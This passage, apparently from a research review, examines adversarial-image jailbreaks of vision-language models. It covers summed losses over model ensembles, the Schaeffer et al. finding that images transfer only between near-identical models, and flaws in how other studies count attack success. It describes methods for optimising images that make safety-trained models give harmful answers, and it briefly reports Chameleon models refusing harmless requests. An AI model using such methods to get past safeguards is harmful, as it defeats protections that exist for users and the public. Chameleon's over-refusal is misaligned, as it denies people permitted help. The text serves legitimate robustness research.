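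The mismatch varies between pairs of models. *When to Ensemble* (2025), a paper on combining language models, compared how three models of similar ability split words from a standard English list. Only 40% to 60% of the words had identical tokens across models. For Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was over 99%. Software can map one vocabulary onto another, but it makes mistakes. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (2025) gives examples in which existing methods matched "equation" with "align", and a token for "ind" with "indows".

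Every model does assign a probability to the target as a whole. Researchers can tokenise the same text separately for each model, add up that model's token losses, and then add the totals. This is probably why work on VLMs has settled on summed losses, although the explanation is a reconstruction and not a reason that Schaeffer and colleagues gave. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (2025) makes the same argument for measuring language models: because token counts differ, it defines the loss on the whole text as a sum of token losses. (Strictly, a model can produce the same text through several sequences of tokens. The loss counts only the standard one, so it slightly understates the text's probability.)

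Researchers can average the probabilities of whole texts even when the models use different tokenisers, but the resulting weights would be extreme. If a long target has a loss of 10 on one model and 20 on another, its probability is about 22,000 times higher on the first. The second model would have a weight of about 0.00005, so it would have almost no effect on the search. Averaging probabilities already strongly favours the easiest model for single labels, and for sentences it favours that model almost exclusively.

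Different tokenisers do not explain every case either. Schaeffer and colleagues also attacked groups of closely related VLMs that share a language model, where they could have averaged logits token by token. Dong and colleagues' comparison for classifiers would be worth repeating on these groups with fixed target responses.

Gradients from several models are harder to add for text attacks than for image attacks. Zou and colleagues note that they can easily add gradients when the models share a tokeniser, because each gradient then has one entry per token in the same vocabulary. All VLMs take pixels as input, so image gradients can always be added. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) avoids the problem for text by using only the losses, and gives more weight to models that the attack has not yet fooled.

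### Unequal influence in an equal sum

Every model has a weight of 1 in the summed loss, but some can influence the image far more than others. One cause is averaging each model's loss over its tokens. Suppose a target has a total loss of 6 on each of two models, but the first splits it into 6 tokens and the second into 12. Adding the token losses treats the models equally. Averaging them gives losses of 1.0 and 0.5, so the second model's gradient counts half as much because its tokeniser splits text more finely. The average also no longer corresponds to the product of probabilities in Schaeffer and colleagues' formula. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* avoids the unequal weighting by dividing every model's total by the same number, the average token count over all models and texts.

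Adding token losses gives longer target responses more weight. At a loss of 0.5 per token, a 200-token answer contributes 100 to the total and a 10-token opening contributes 5. The search can therefore reduce the total more by improving the fit to the long answer, even if the short opening is enough to determine whether the model complies. Averaging over tokens would correct this imbalance between prompts but bring back the one between tokenisers.

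Even when two VLMs give the target the same probability, a small change to the image may affect one much more than the other. Suppose their gradients have lengths of 10 and 1 and are at right angles, as Liu and colleagues found to be nearly true for different classifiers. A small step against the summed gradient then lowers the first model's loss 100 times as fast as the second's. The second model's gradient has more influence on the step only once the first's has shrunk.

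A common remedy is to put the gradients on the same scale before adding them. Zou and colleagues clip each gradient to unit length, and Chen and colleagues divide each model's gradient by its length. Rescaling changes the objective as well as the speed of the search. For example, suppose an image has a single pixel, and one model's loss is lowest at 0 and the other's at 1. The rescaled gradients are equal and opposite at every value between 0 and 1, so the search can stop at any of them, even though the summed loss may have a clear minimum.

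Researchers can also set the weights explicitly. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) alters images so that others cannot usefully train VLMs on them. It adds the losses of several surrogates with weights that sum to 1, in the hope that the protection will hold against unknown models. However, nobody knows in advance which surrogate most resembles the unknown model. Chen and colleagues attacked a held-out transformer classifier using an ensemble of five convolutional networks and one transformer. They concluded that with older methods, the convolutional networks "overwhelmed" the information from the transformer, the only surrogate similar to the target. Those methods averaged logits, but a sum of losses carries the same risk.

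*VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) adds the losses of two to four VLMs. Its images had no detectable effect on BLIP-2, even when BLIP-2 was in the ensemble. Liu and Lao suggest three possible reasons, including a related problem called gradient dilution, but have not tested which is correct.

The choice of models may matter as much as their weights in the sum. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports clear gains from selecting a few strong and complementary surrogates, even with plain averaging. Its attack targets vision encoders rather than whole VLMs, so the same selection may not suit attacks that use the language model's output.

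### The cost of each extra model

At every step, each model in the ensemble needs its own calculation from pixels to loss and back. Each model also takes up memory. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model occupy about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision, so eight such models need about 112 gigabytes before any calculation begins. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, describe adding the losses of all the models as the most straightforward route to transfer, but consider it too demanding of computing resources as the number of models grows. They keep one VLM in the search and replace the others with small classifiers trained to predict whether each model would answer and whether the answer would be harmful. This uses fewer computing resources, but the result depends on how accurate the classifiers are on images unlike their training images.

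Prompts are much easier to add than models, because researchers can use a few at each step and still cover a large collection over the whole search. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest dataset has 48,000 training prompts, whereas their ensembles have at most eight VLMs. The double sum treats prompts and models alike, but on these numbers alone, there is far more reason to expect an image to work with a new prompt than on a new model.

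Results from text attacks suggest that extra models can help, though unevenly. Zou and colleagues made suffixes with two Vicuna models, then made another after adding two Guanaco models. The success rate rose from 2.6% to 37.6% on Claude 1 and from 34.3% to 47.4% on GPT-3.5, but fell from 34.5% to 29.1% on GPT-4. The comparison slightly favours the smaller ensemble, because its figures are for the better of two suffixes and the larger ensemble had only one. With so few suffixes, chance could account for some of the differences.

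### How common the loss is

Schaeffer and colleagues cite six papers for their statement that this loss is common, but the papers are more varied than the statement suggests. *Image Hijacks* fits well because it minimises cross-entropy summed over many prompts and extends the method to more than one model. But some of its attacks use a full probability distribution as the target for each token, so the cross-entropy is not the negative log-likelihood of a single text. Another of the six, *Jailbreak in Pieces* by Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), matches image embeddings instead of raising the probability of a response.

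The statement is also more convincing for the loss on one model than for the sum over several. Schaeffer and colleagues mention ensembles for only two of the six earlier papers they review, *Image Hijacks* (two VLMs) and *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* by Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024 (three VLMs). The sum over models has since become more familiar. Liu and Lao use it directly, *Mosaic* uses the equivalent average, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as the obvious starting point, to be replaced by a method that uses fewer resources.

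## Transfer tests across more than 40 vision-language models

Schaeffer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) applied the summed loss to more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised images on one or several models, then tested them on others. The images transferred only between nearly identical models, and in one case a single difference in training prevented transfer even between such models.

### A family of models built for comparison

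Most of the models come from the Prismatic suite, which Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Prismatic VLMs* to find out which design choices improve a VLM. Every model in the suite has the three-part design described earlier, with a two-layer connector that converts each patch separately.

Karamcheti and colleagues usually changed one design choice at a time. They also fixed the random starting values and the order of the training examples, so two models with the same parts can begin training in the same state. Researchers can therefore test whether an image still works after a single known change to the model, which is rarely possible with VLMs from different developers.

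The standard recipe keeps the encoder's weights fixed during training because updating them made the models markedly worse. Two Prismatic models with the same encoder and input size therefore convert an image into the same patch embeddings. If an adversarial image works on one model and fails on the other, the difference must come from the connector or the language model.

The original suite relied mostly on language models without safety training. Schaeffer and colleagues used its training code to build 18 more VLMs, combining six safety-trained language models with three choices of encoder: CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP together with DINOv2. CLIP and SigLIP are trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2 on images alone. The researchers classed none of the 18 VLMs as having safety training of their own. But Prismatic's standard training data include 40,000 text-only conversations, some with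 refusals, and Karamcheti and colleagues found that these conversations gave the models at least minimal safeguards.

### Prompts and scores

Schaeffer and colleagues used three datasets of harmful prompts paired with target responses. AdvBench, which has the formulaic openings described earlier, supplied 416 prompts for optimising the image and 104 for testing it. The second dataset comes from conversations in which people deliberately provoked a model into harmful answers. The researchers edited these by hand and cut the set to AdvBench's size. For the third, Claude 3 Opus wrote prompts on 51 topics and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote the answers. After filtering, this dataset had 48,000 pairs for optimisation and 12,000 for testing.

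The researchers measured success by the loss on the test prompts. Because the loss penalises paraphrases, they also had Claude 3 Opus rate answers that each model wrote itself, from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions). They rescaled these ratings to 0–1 and called the result the harmful-yet-helpful score. They dropped two other judge models because these often disagreed with the researchers' own judgement.

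The score is an average rating, not an attack success rate. If the rescaling is linear, a score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5 out of 5. A score of 50% could mean that every answer was mildly harmful, or that half were fully harmful and half were safe. It is therefore hard to tell from an intermediate score how many attacks succeeded.

### One attacked model

Schaeffer and colleagues first optimised images on each of 30 VLMs separately. They varied the dataset, and started some images from random noise and others from a photograph. The loss did not require the image to stay close to its starting point.

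Every image succeeded on the model it was optimized against, usually within 500 steps, about 1% of a full run. VLMs built on safety-trained language models took no longer to attack than the rest. Building a VLM can undo some safety training, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly the attack would work on VLMs whose developers repeat the safety training at the end.

The images also worked on test prompts not used in the search, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues call them universal. But the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so the images might still fail on new kinds of requests.

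None of the images transferred, even between models that shared an encoder or a language model, and regardless of whether the language model had safety training. The tests covered up to 870 pairs of models for each combination of dataset and starting image, with 30 attacked models and up to 29 others to test each image on.

Images failed to transfer even between models with the same encoder. These models receive the same patch embeddings from an image, so a better match between encoders would not have helped. An image that jailbreaks one of them but not another must depend on how the first model's connector and language model handle the embeddings.

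Some pairs of models had even more in common. The 30 models include two versions of a VLM built from CLIP and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of them labelled a control. Karamcheti and colleagues trained their control models with the same data and budget as LLaVA 1.5, an earlier open VLM, and trained their full models on more data and for longer. Images did not transfer between these two versions either.

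### Eight attacked models

Schaeffer and colleagues formed three ensembles of eight VLMs and optimised one image on each. Every image worked on all eight members of its ensemble with test prompts, but on no model outside it. Earlier work on classifiers and text had given good reason to expect that an ensemble would improve transfer. The judge scored each member separately, so a failure on one member would have been visible even if the average loss was low.

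The search took about as many steps for eight models as for one and reached the same loss, but each step required eight times the computation. Running the search for much longer still did not produce transfer.

If lowering the loss on some of the eight models had seriously conflicted with lowering it on others, the search should have slowed down or settled at a higher loss. It did neither, so there must be a great many images that have a low loss on all eight, and the search can easily find one. Each added model rules out some images but leaves plenty that depend on peculiarities of the models in the ensemble. A low loss on eight models is therefore hardly better evidence that an image will transfer to a ninth than a low loss on one model.

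A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each model's score is w · x, where x is the list of pixel values and w is the model's list of weights, and the image succeeds when the score reaches 1. Schaeffer and colleagues' images have 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, or 786,432 values. Eight models impose only eight equations on these values, which leaves infinitely many solutions. If the search starts from a blank image and follows the gradients, the resulting image is a sum of multiples of the eight attacked models' weights. A ninth model whose weights are at right angles to all eight gives this image a score of 0, however high the image scores on the other eight.

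The images worked on held-out prompts but not on held-out models. If each prompt on a given model had its own unrelated weights, an image fitted to some prompts would do nothing for the rest, so in terms of this calculation the weights for different prompts on one model must overlap heavily. The same search could therefore produce images that were universal across prompts but did not transfer to new models.

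Schaeffer and colleagues compare their result with *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023), which tested how many pictures a single perturbation can make a classifier mislabel at once, each with its own arbitrarily chosen label. With 224 × 224 pixel pictures, this worked for every picture in batches of up to about 160.

Fort also estimated what this implies about the classifier. Imagine the space around each picture as divided into N regions, each with one of C labels at random. A perturbation that moves every picture into some region gives all n of them the right labels with probability (1/C)ⁿ, so a solution should exist only if

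N · (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1

With 1,000 labels and 160 pictures, N would have to be at least 10⁴⁸⁰. Under this crude model, it is less surprising that satisfying eight VLMs is easy.

The comparison is less exact for ensembles. When Fort averaged the logits of up to ten small classifiers, larger ensembles reduced the number of pictures that one perturbation could control. Those pictures had only 32 × 32 pixels, and Fort deliberately pushed the perturbation to its limit with 128 pictures at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues' images had 256 times as many adjustable values, so eight VLMs may have been too few for a similar effect to appear. They conjecture that this large number of adjustable values explains the lack of transfer.

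### One difference at a time

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer between closely related models, where it should be easiest. They optimised images on a VLM made from CLIP and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna 1.5 language model, trained in one pass over the data used for LLaVA 1.5. They tested these images on models that had started from the same weights, including the same randomly initialised connector.

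Three of the related models were trained on extra data. One used LVIS-Instruct-4V, which contains detailed examples that GPT-4V wrote about photographs. Another used LRV-Instruct, which adds variety, including charts and scientific diagrams. The third used both. On these three models, the image raised the harmful-yet-helpful score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

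The same three models gave more harmful and useful answers, but their loss on the target responses fell only slightly, meaning they were not much more likely to give the particular answers the image was optimised for. Measuring transfer by the loss alone would have missed most of it.

Another relative was trained in two stages, the first of which adjusted only the connector, using 558,000 pictures with short captions. The attacked model skipped that stage. Karamcheti and colleagues found the stage unnecessary, since leaving it out slightly improved overall performance and reduced training compute by 20% to 25%.

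Although the two recipes produce models of similar ability, images did not transfer from the one-stage model to the two-stage model at all. The extra captions probably don't fully explain this, because transfer to the other three relatives was still partly successful despite their extra data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the language model stays fixed during the first stage, so two-stage training amounts to starting the main stage with a different connector. They conclude that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and the images were optimised only on the one-stage model.

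The last set of related models was trained for more epochs, or passes over the same data. An image optimised on the model after one epoch worked best on versions trained for 1.25 and 1.5 epochs, less well after two epochs, and hardly at all after three. The score on the three-epoch model was about 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack.

That last gap may not be meaningful. Schaeffer and colleagues saw success rates vary by about 10 percentage points on many VLMs from random sampling alone, with no adversarial image. The decline over successive versions is more convincing than any single score. It also continued past two epochs of training, the point at which Karamcheti and colleagues found that performance levelled off. The image was apparently sensitive to changes in the weights that had little effect on ordinary tasks.

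Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the model's internal representations as training continues, but this is an interpretation, since they did not measure those representations in this experiment. The first part of the curve is the practical concern for developers who fine-tune a public VLM, because an image made for the public version may still work on a lightly modified one.

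### Eight close relatives

These relatives and the original model form a group of nine: the one-stage model, its two-stage counterpart, four versions with longer training, and three with extra data. Schaeffer and colleagues used the group to test whether an ensemble helps when its members closely resemble the target. For each target, they optimised images on the other eight models. They also tried ensembles of two models chosen to be as close to the target as possible.

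Transfer improved as the number of attacked models rose from one to two to eight. With eight, the score on the held-out model came close to the maximum. The two-stage model was again the exception, and even an image optimised on all eight related models had no effect on it.

The improvement in transfer from two models to eight is good evidence that the number of models matters. The ensembles of two already contained close matches to the target, so the models added to make eight were mostly less similar to it. If only similarity mattered, adding them should have made little difference.

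The earlier calculation can accommodate both this success and the failure of the mixed ensembles. Give every model's weights a length of 1, and let the dot product of any two models' weights be the same number s, which measures how much they overlap. Following the gradients from a blank image until K models have a score of 1 gives a held-out model a score of

K·s / (1 + (K − 1)·s)

The table gives this score for three degrees of overlap.

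| Overlap between any two models | 1 attacked model | 2 attacked models | 8 attacked models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Only the parts of the weights that models share add up across the ensemble. An attack on eight models therefore gets most of the way to success on a related held-out model when the overlap is large, but achieves almost nothing when there is hardly any. With an overlap of 0.01, it would take 99 models to reach a score of 0.5. Real VLMs are not linear, so these numbers are not predictions, but they suggest that the failure of three ensembles of eight does not rule out success with a much larger one.

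Schaeffer and colleagues describe the models that allow transfer as "highly similar" to the target and acknowledge that they have no mathematical definition of the phrase. Without one, the finding is close to circular. Like the others, the two-stage model differs from the one-stage model in one respect, and it has the same encoder, language model and connector design. Before the experiment showed a lack of transfer, there was no clear reason to consider it less similar than a model trained for three times as long. A useful definition would have to predict transfer from the models themselves. Gupta and colleagues later proposed measuring similarity by how closely the models' internal representations align.

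An attacker would also struggle to meet the condition. The experiment required eight models with the same encoder and original language model as the target, nearly all trained from the same starting point. Outsiders are unlikely to have such a collection for a closed commercial model, but are more likely to have one for a service built on a public VLM, since the original and many fine-tuned versions may be available.

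### One loss and mostly one design

All six experiments minimise the negative log-likelihood of fixed target responses. The responses differ across the three datasets but the loss does not, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the models or the search. To test whether the loss was responsible for the transfer results, researchers would have to attack the same models with a different objective and compare the results on the same held-out models.

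The search method was also fairly simple. Schaeffer and colleagues say that limited computing resources kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings significantly. Chen and colleagues found that a different search greatly improved transfer on object detectors, which gives this possibility some support.

Of the 30 models attacked individually, all but DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL came from the Prismatic family and its extensions. The models in this family share the same kind of connector and much of their training data, which should have made transfer easier, so the lack of transfer is more striking. But a finding about one family may not extend to VLMs with other designs. Karamcheti and colleagues did not study connectors that compress the picture into fewer vectors, and they left open whether their conclusions hold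 for language models with 70 billion parameters or more. The largest language models in the 30 attacked VLMs have 13 billion.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) describes attacks on Chameleon, a family of models that process images and text together instead of connecting a separate vision encoder to a language model. Transfer was a problem there too, so the problem is not confined to VLMs with separate vision encoders. However, Chameleon was the only open model family with that architecture at the time, and its models were so cautious that they often refused harmless requests.

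Schaeffer and colleagues take their failures to suggest that VLMs may be more robust to transferred images than language models are to transferred text, but they expressly do not rule out transferable image attacks. Their held-out models were all open, so they did not test the images on commercial services. They also question an earlier report of successful transfer by Niu and colleagues, partly because of how it counted successes.

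## Conflicting reports of transfer and how success is counted

Published results on transfer between VLMs seem to contradict each other. Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*, optimised images on three VLMs together and reported success rates of up to 59% on other VLMs. *Image Hijacks* reports a 0% success rate in a similar test, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer except between closely related models, even when they attacked eight VLMs at a time. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies counted as success and what they compared their results with.

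### Four outcomes that one success rate can hide

An adversarial image can lower a held-out model's loss on the target response, change its answer, stop it from refusing, or make it give a harmful and useful answer. Only the last is a complete jailbreak, and the other three can happen without it.

A harmless example would be a VLM trained to refuse requests for recipes. The target response is "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup". With an ordinary photo, the model answers "Sorry, I can't help with recipes." The table classifies some answers it might give with an adversarial image instead.

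| Answer with the adversarial image | Lower loss? | Changed answer? | No refusal? | Useful answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same refusal, although the target's probability has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand | Yes | No | No | No |
| "I'm afraid recipes are off limits." | Possibly | Yes | No | No |
| "The picture shows coloured dots." | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Sure, here is a recipe for lentil soup", and nothing more | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
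| "Soften an onion, add lentils and stock, and simmer for 30 minutes." | Possibly not | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A success rate also needs a baseline, because models sometimes answer such requests without any attack. Suppose that with an ordinary photo, a model gives a useful recipe for 20 of 100 requests, refuses 75 and answers 5 with something irrelevant. With the adversarial image, it still gives 20 useful recipes, but it refuses only 30 requests and gives 50 irrelevant answers. A researcher who counts every non-refusal as a success will see the rate rise from 25% to 70% and report strong transfer, while one who counts only useful answers will see it stay at 20% and report none. Without the baseline, the second researcher might credit the image with a 20% success rate, even though it produced no more useful recipes than the ordinary photo.

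Schaeffer and colleagues complain that studies of VLM jailbreaks sometimes omit the baseline or don't explain how they computed the attack success rate. Some later work is more careful. For example, Cui and colleagues list each model's score without an attack next to its scores under attack, and use a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) uses a scale that separates refusal, misunderstanding, partial compliance and full compliance. All three of its judges agreed on 84.3% of answers. Only 3.8% of the disagreements were between refusal and full compliance, while about two thirds were between misunderstanding and either refusal or full compliance. Judges can therefore usually tell a refusal from real help, but they disagree more about off-topic and muddled answers, which some studies count as successes and others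 as failures.

The same study counts an attack as successful if any of five answers complies fully. If a model complied 10% of the time and its answers were independent, this rule would give a success rate of 41%. The rule makes sense for an attacker who can ask again, but the baseline should then get five attempts too.

### Four tests of jointly optimised images

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) attacked three of four VLMs at a time and tested each image on the fourth. In both studies and the two already discussed, the researchers raised the probability of fixed target responses on two or three frozen models together.

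| | Attacked together | Held out | Baseline | Counted as success | Success on held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Image Hijacks* | LLaVA and InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 0% on LLaVA with an unmodified photo | Exact match with the target | 0% |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Three Llama 3.2 Vision models | A fourth from the same family | Practically zero for an exact command | Exact match with the target | No effective transfer |
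| Niu and colleagues | Three versions of MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2, LLaVA, MiniGPT-v2 and InstructBLIP | None | Any relevant answer, even one that only rephrases the request | 28% to 59% |
| Rahmatullaev and colleagues | Three of Phi-3.5, Llama 3.2, Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 | The remaining one | 2% to 19%, without an image | A judge model rates the answer unsafe | 2% to 32% |

The two studies with the strictest rule found no transfer, and the one with the loosest rule and no baseline found the most.

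### When only an exact match counts

The ensemble test in *Image Hijacks* aimed to make the models answer any ordinary question with one fixed sentence, not to jailbreak them. The image succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. The researchers tried several settings and reported the run with the lowest final loss on BLIP-2, a choice that favoured transfer.

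However, the image did lower BLIP-2's loss on the target sentence, from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during the search. If these figures are averages per token, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for each token, and a ten-token sentence would have a probability of about one in ten trillion. The loss can therefore fall this far while the success rate stays at 0%. The researchers took the falling loss as a sign that a larger ensemble might produce an image that transfers, but Schaeffer and colleagues' later ensembles of eight models did not.

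*Image Hijacks* also includes jailbreaks of LLaVA alone, for which the researchers judged the answers to the test requests by hand. An unmodified photo of the Eiffel Tower had a success rate of 4%. Images that differed only slightly from a normal photo reached 92%, but those with no limit on the changes reached only 64%. After examining the failures, the researchers suspected that the less restricted images made the model reproduce the target wording without going on to answer the request. This is the same gap between loss and usefulness that Zhu and colleagues found in text attacks, so freely adjustable pixels do not always avoid it.

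Aichberger and colleagues optimised a patch covering about a seventh of the screen to make an agent issue a particular 33-token command. The patch worked at least nine times out of ten on the ensemble of models it was optimised on. It did not transfer effectively to a held-out model, though it slightly raised the command's probability there. The held-out model was the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The ensemble contained the instruction-tuned model of that size and both versions of the 11-billion-parameter model, so only the held-out model's combination of size and training was new.

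An exact-match rule can hide a large effect on a long target. A model that gave each of the 33 tokens a probability of 90% would write the whole command in only 3% of samples. But it would write the command every time if it always picked the most probable token. Aichberger and colleagues also tested their patches that way, so the held-out model must have been far from producing the command. Exact matching is also the right rule for this attack, since a garbled command does nothing.

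The patches generalised much better to new inputs than to new models. A patch made for a single screenshot never worked on other screenshots, but patches optimised over 12 prompts and 12 screenshots worked at least 75% of the time on new prompts and screenshots. Adding two more models to the search did not make the patches transfer to new models.

### What the 59% figure contains

Niu and colleagues sorted successful answers into three types. In the first, the model responds directly with harmful content. In the second, the answer partly addresses the request and partly describes harmful content in the image. In the third, the model repeats or rephrases the request and adds little information. The published success rate includes all three.

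They also made two images with the three-model ensemble and reported the images' average success rate and a higher combined rate, which apparently counts a request as successful if either image works. The table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

| Held-out model | Two images combined, all three types | Two images combined, direct harmful answers | Average image, direct harmful answers |
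|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59% | 59% | 42% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 59% | 25% | 13% |
| InstructBLIP | 33% | 6% | 6% |
| LLaVA | 28% | 28% | 21% |

The average image drew direct harmful answers from mPLUG-Owl2 about three times as often as from MiniGPT-v2, although both models are at 59% in the first column.

Schaeffer and colleagues had used one of the same prompt datasets as the earlier paper but got very different results. They wrote that they were not sure why and offered five conjectures, some of which fit that paper better than others.

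Niu and colleagues state that they counted irrelevant answers as failures. This conflicts with one conjecture, that they counted any answer that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that some papers in the field misreport their methods and that only the code reveals what happened, but they do not say that Niu and colleagues' paper is one of them.

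Another objection concerns the starting image. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Niu and colleagues began the search from a harmful picture, such as a grenade, and paired it with a related request, so an answer describing the picture could count as a success of the second type. However, Niu and colleagues report that they started the images for this kind of attack from plain grey. They used pictures of weapons and drugs in a separate attack that adds small changes to existing images, so the objection seems to apply to that experiment.

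The objection to the three types is better founded. Schaeffer and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is both harmful and useful, which rules out the third type and much of the second. They also could not find an explanation of how Niu and colleagues assigned answers to types, or the examples promised in the appendix.

The most serious problem is that Niu and colleagues don't report how often the held-out models answer harmful requests with an ordinary image or no image. Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA, without an image, a request that Niu and colleagues present as a successful transfer to that model, and it gave almost the same answer. This is only one example, but Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the reported rates for LLaVA, around 25%, are close to what they measured across their own VLMs without an attack.

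They also object that many of the reported differences are too small to interpret. Rates in Niu and colleagues' results often differ by about 5 percentage points, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues saw swings of 10 points from random sampling alone. This matters most for the claim that larger ensembles transfer better. Adding a third model to the ensemble raised the success rate of a single image by 1 to 7 points on all four held-out models. With 100 test requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so these gains could easily be due to chance. On every held-out model, the average rate for two images made with all three models is lower than the rate for the image made with two models (42% versus 49% on mPLUG-Owl2, for example).

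Transfer to mPLUG-Owl2 is still possible. The significance of its average of 42% direct harmful answers depends on how often the model normally answers such requests. If it normally answered 40% of them, the result would be unremarkable. However, the order of the held-out models does not look like the result of transfer. InstructBLIP gave the fewest direct harmful answers, even though Schaeffer and colleagues list it as having the same vision encoder as MiniGPT-4. The rates may mainly reflect how readily each model answers harmful requests without the adversarial images.

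### One held-out model above its baseline

Rahmatullaev and colleagues did measure a baseline, which makes their results easier to interpret. They used two versions of the target response. In one, the target was always the same agreeable phrase, and in the other, the search picked a phrase at random from a set at each step. These are the success rates on each model when the ensemble consisted of the other three:

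| Held-out model | No image, no attack | Image made with one phrase | Image made with varied phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11 billion parameters) | 2.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (2 billion) | 3.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 18.5% | 31.4% | 32.2% |

The paper's abstract presents the attack as transferring to unseen architectures, but only LLaVA is clearly above its baseline. The results discussion more accurately describes a trend for LLaVA. A reader who doesn't know the baseline could mistake 31.4% for the size of the effect, which was an increase of about 13 percentage points.

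Even that increase may not be entirely due to the optimisation, because the baseline had no image and so does not show what an ordinary photo would have done. The transferred images were also no more effective on LLaVA than text-only attacks. A GCG suffix reached 33.2%, and starting the model's answer with the agreeable phrase reached 45.3%.

The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. Rahmatullaev and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and showed it each answer without the request. An answer that repeats a harmful idea but gives no help could therefore count as a success. They also compared Llama Guard with the judging procedure of SafeBench, the benchmark that supplied the requests. The success rate on LLaVA was 38.4% under the SafeBench procedure and 28.9% under Llama Guard. On Phi-3.5, it was 3.8% under the SafeBench procedure and 16.1% under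 Llama Guard. The baseline and the attacks on LLaVA had the same judge, so the choice of judge does not explain the increase, but the increase might have been much larger or smaller with a different one.

In attacks on a single model, the varied phrases raised the success rate on that model from 20.5% to 93.4% for Phi-3.5 and from 43.2% to 87.3% for LLaVA. They made almost no difference on held-out models. Yang and colleagues had reported that a looser target improved transfer for text attacks, but it did not do so for these images. However, the target was loosened only to a limited degree, because each phrase still had to appear word for word.

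### Changed answers and delivered targets

Liu and Lao measured changes to the answer separately from whether the attack delivered its target phrase. In their tests, a user asks an ordinary question about a photo, and the attacker wants the answer to include a chosen phrase, such as a web address or an advertising slogan. They collected 6,615 pairs of answers, each with one to the clean photo and one to an adversarial version.

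| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| Judge model found a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| Any content related to the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| Target phrase word for word, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The same attack succeeds two thirds of the time or almost never, depending on the rule for counting success. Most of the 50 pairs with related content are weak cases, since in 31 of them the answer contained only fragments on the same theme as the target.

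Liu and Lao measured the share of answers that changed between clean and adversarial photos, but made no comparison with photos carrying random noise of the same strength, which might also have changed the wording. They describe checking the judge against a human labeller, but the labeller was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models agreed well on whether the target had appeared, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

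These figures do not measure how well the summed loss works. Liu and Lao first used the loss to optimise an image on two to four VLMs. They then passed this image through AnyAttack, a pretrained network that converts an image into faint noise, and added the noise to an ordinary photo. The tested models saw only the altered photo. Liu and Lao suspect that the conversion erased the details of the target, so the original images might have delivered the target much more often.

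They also conclude that larger ensembles disrupt more models, because the share of changed answers rose from 50.0% with two models to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. But they tested each ensemble's photos only on its own members. One member was always BLIP-2, whose answers never changed, and adding models reduced its share of the test. Leaving BLIP-2 out removes the trend:

| Models in the ensemble | Changed answers, all members | Members other than BLIP-2 | Changed answers, without BLIP-2 | Target-related content, without BLIP-2 |
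|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 1 of 2 (50.0%) | 100% | 10 of 735 pairs (1.4%) |
| 3 | 66.2% | 2 of 3 (66.7%) | 99.3% | 19 of 1,470 pairs (1.3%) |
| 4 | 74.7% | 3 of 4 (75.0%) | 99.6% | 21 of 2,205 pairs (1.0%) |

Nearly every answer from the other models changed at every ensemble size, so the share of changed answers could hardly rise as the ensemble grew. The rate of target-related content did not rise either, though the counts are small and the mix of models differs from row to row.

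Liu and Lao offer three conjectures about why BLIP-2 never changed:

- AnyAttack may have removed the part of the signal that affects BLIP-2, because nobody had calibrated it for models with BLIP-2's kind of connector.
- BLIP-2 may have lost the noise when its software halved the photo's width and height and its connector compressed the result into 32 vectors.
- The search may have neglected BLIP-2 because its gradients were smaller than those of the other models. This is the gradient dilution that can occur when researchers add losses.

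They propose giving the original optimised image directly to BLIP-2 to help decide between the first and third explanations.

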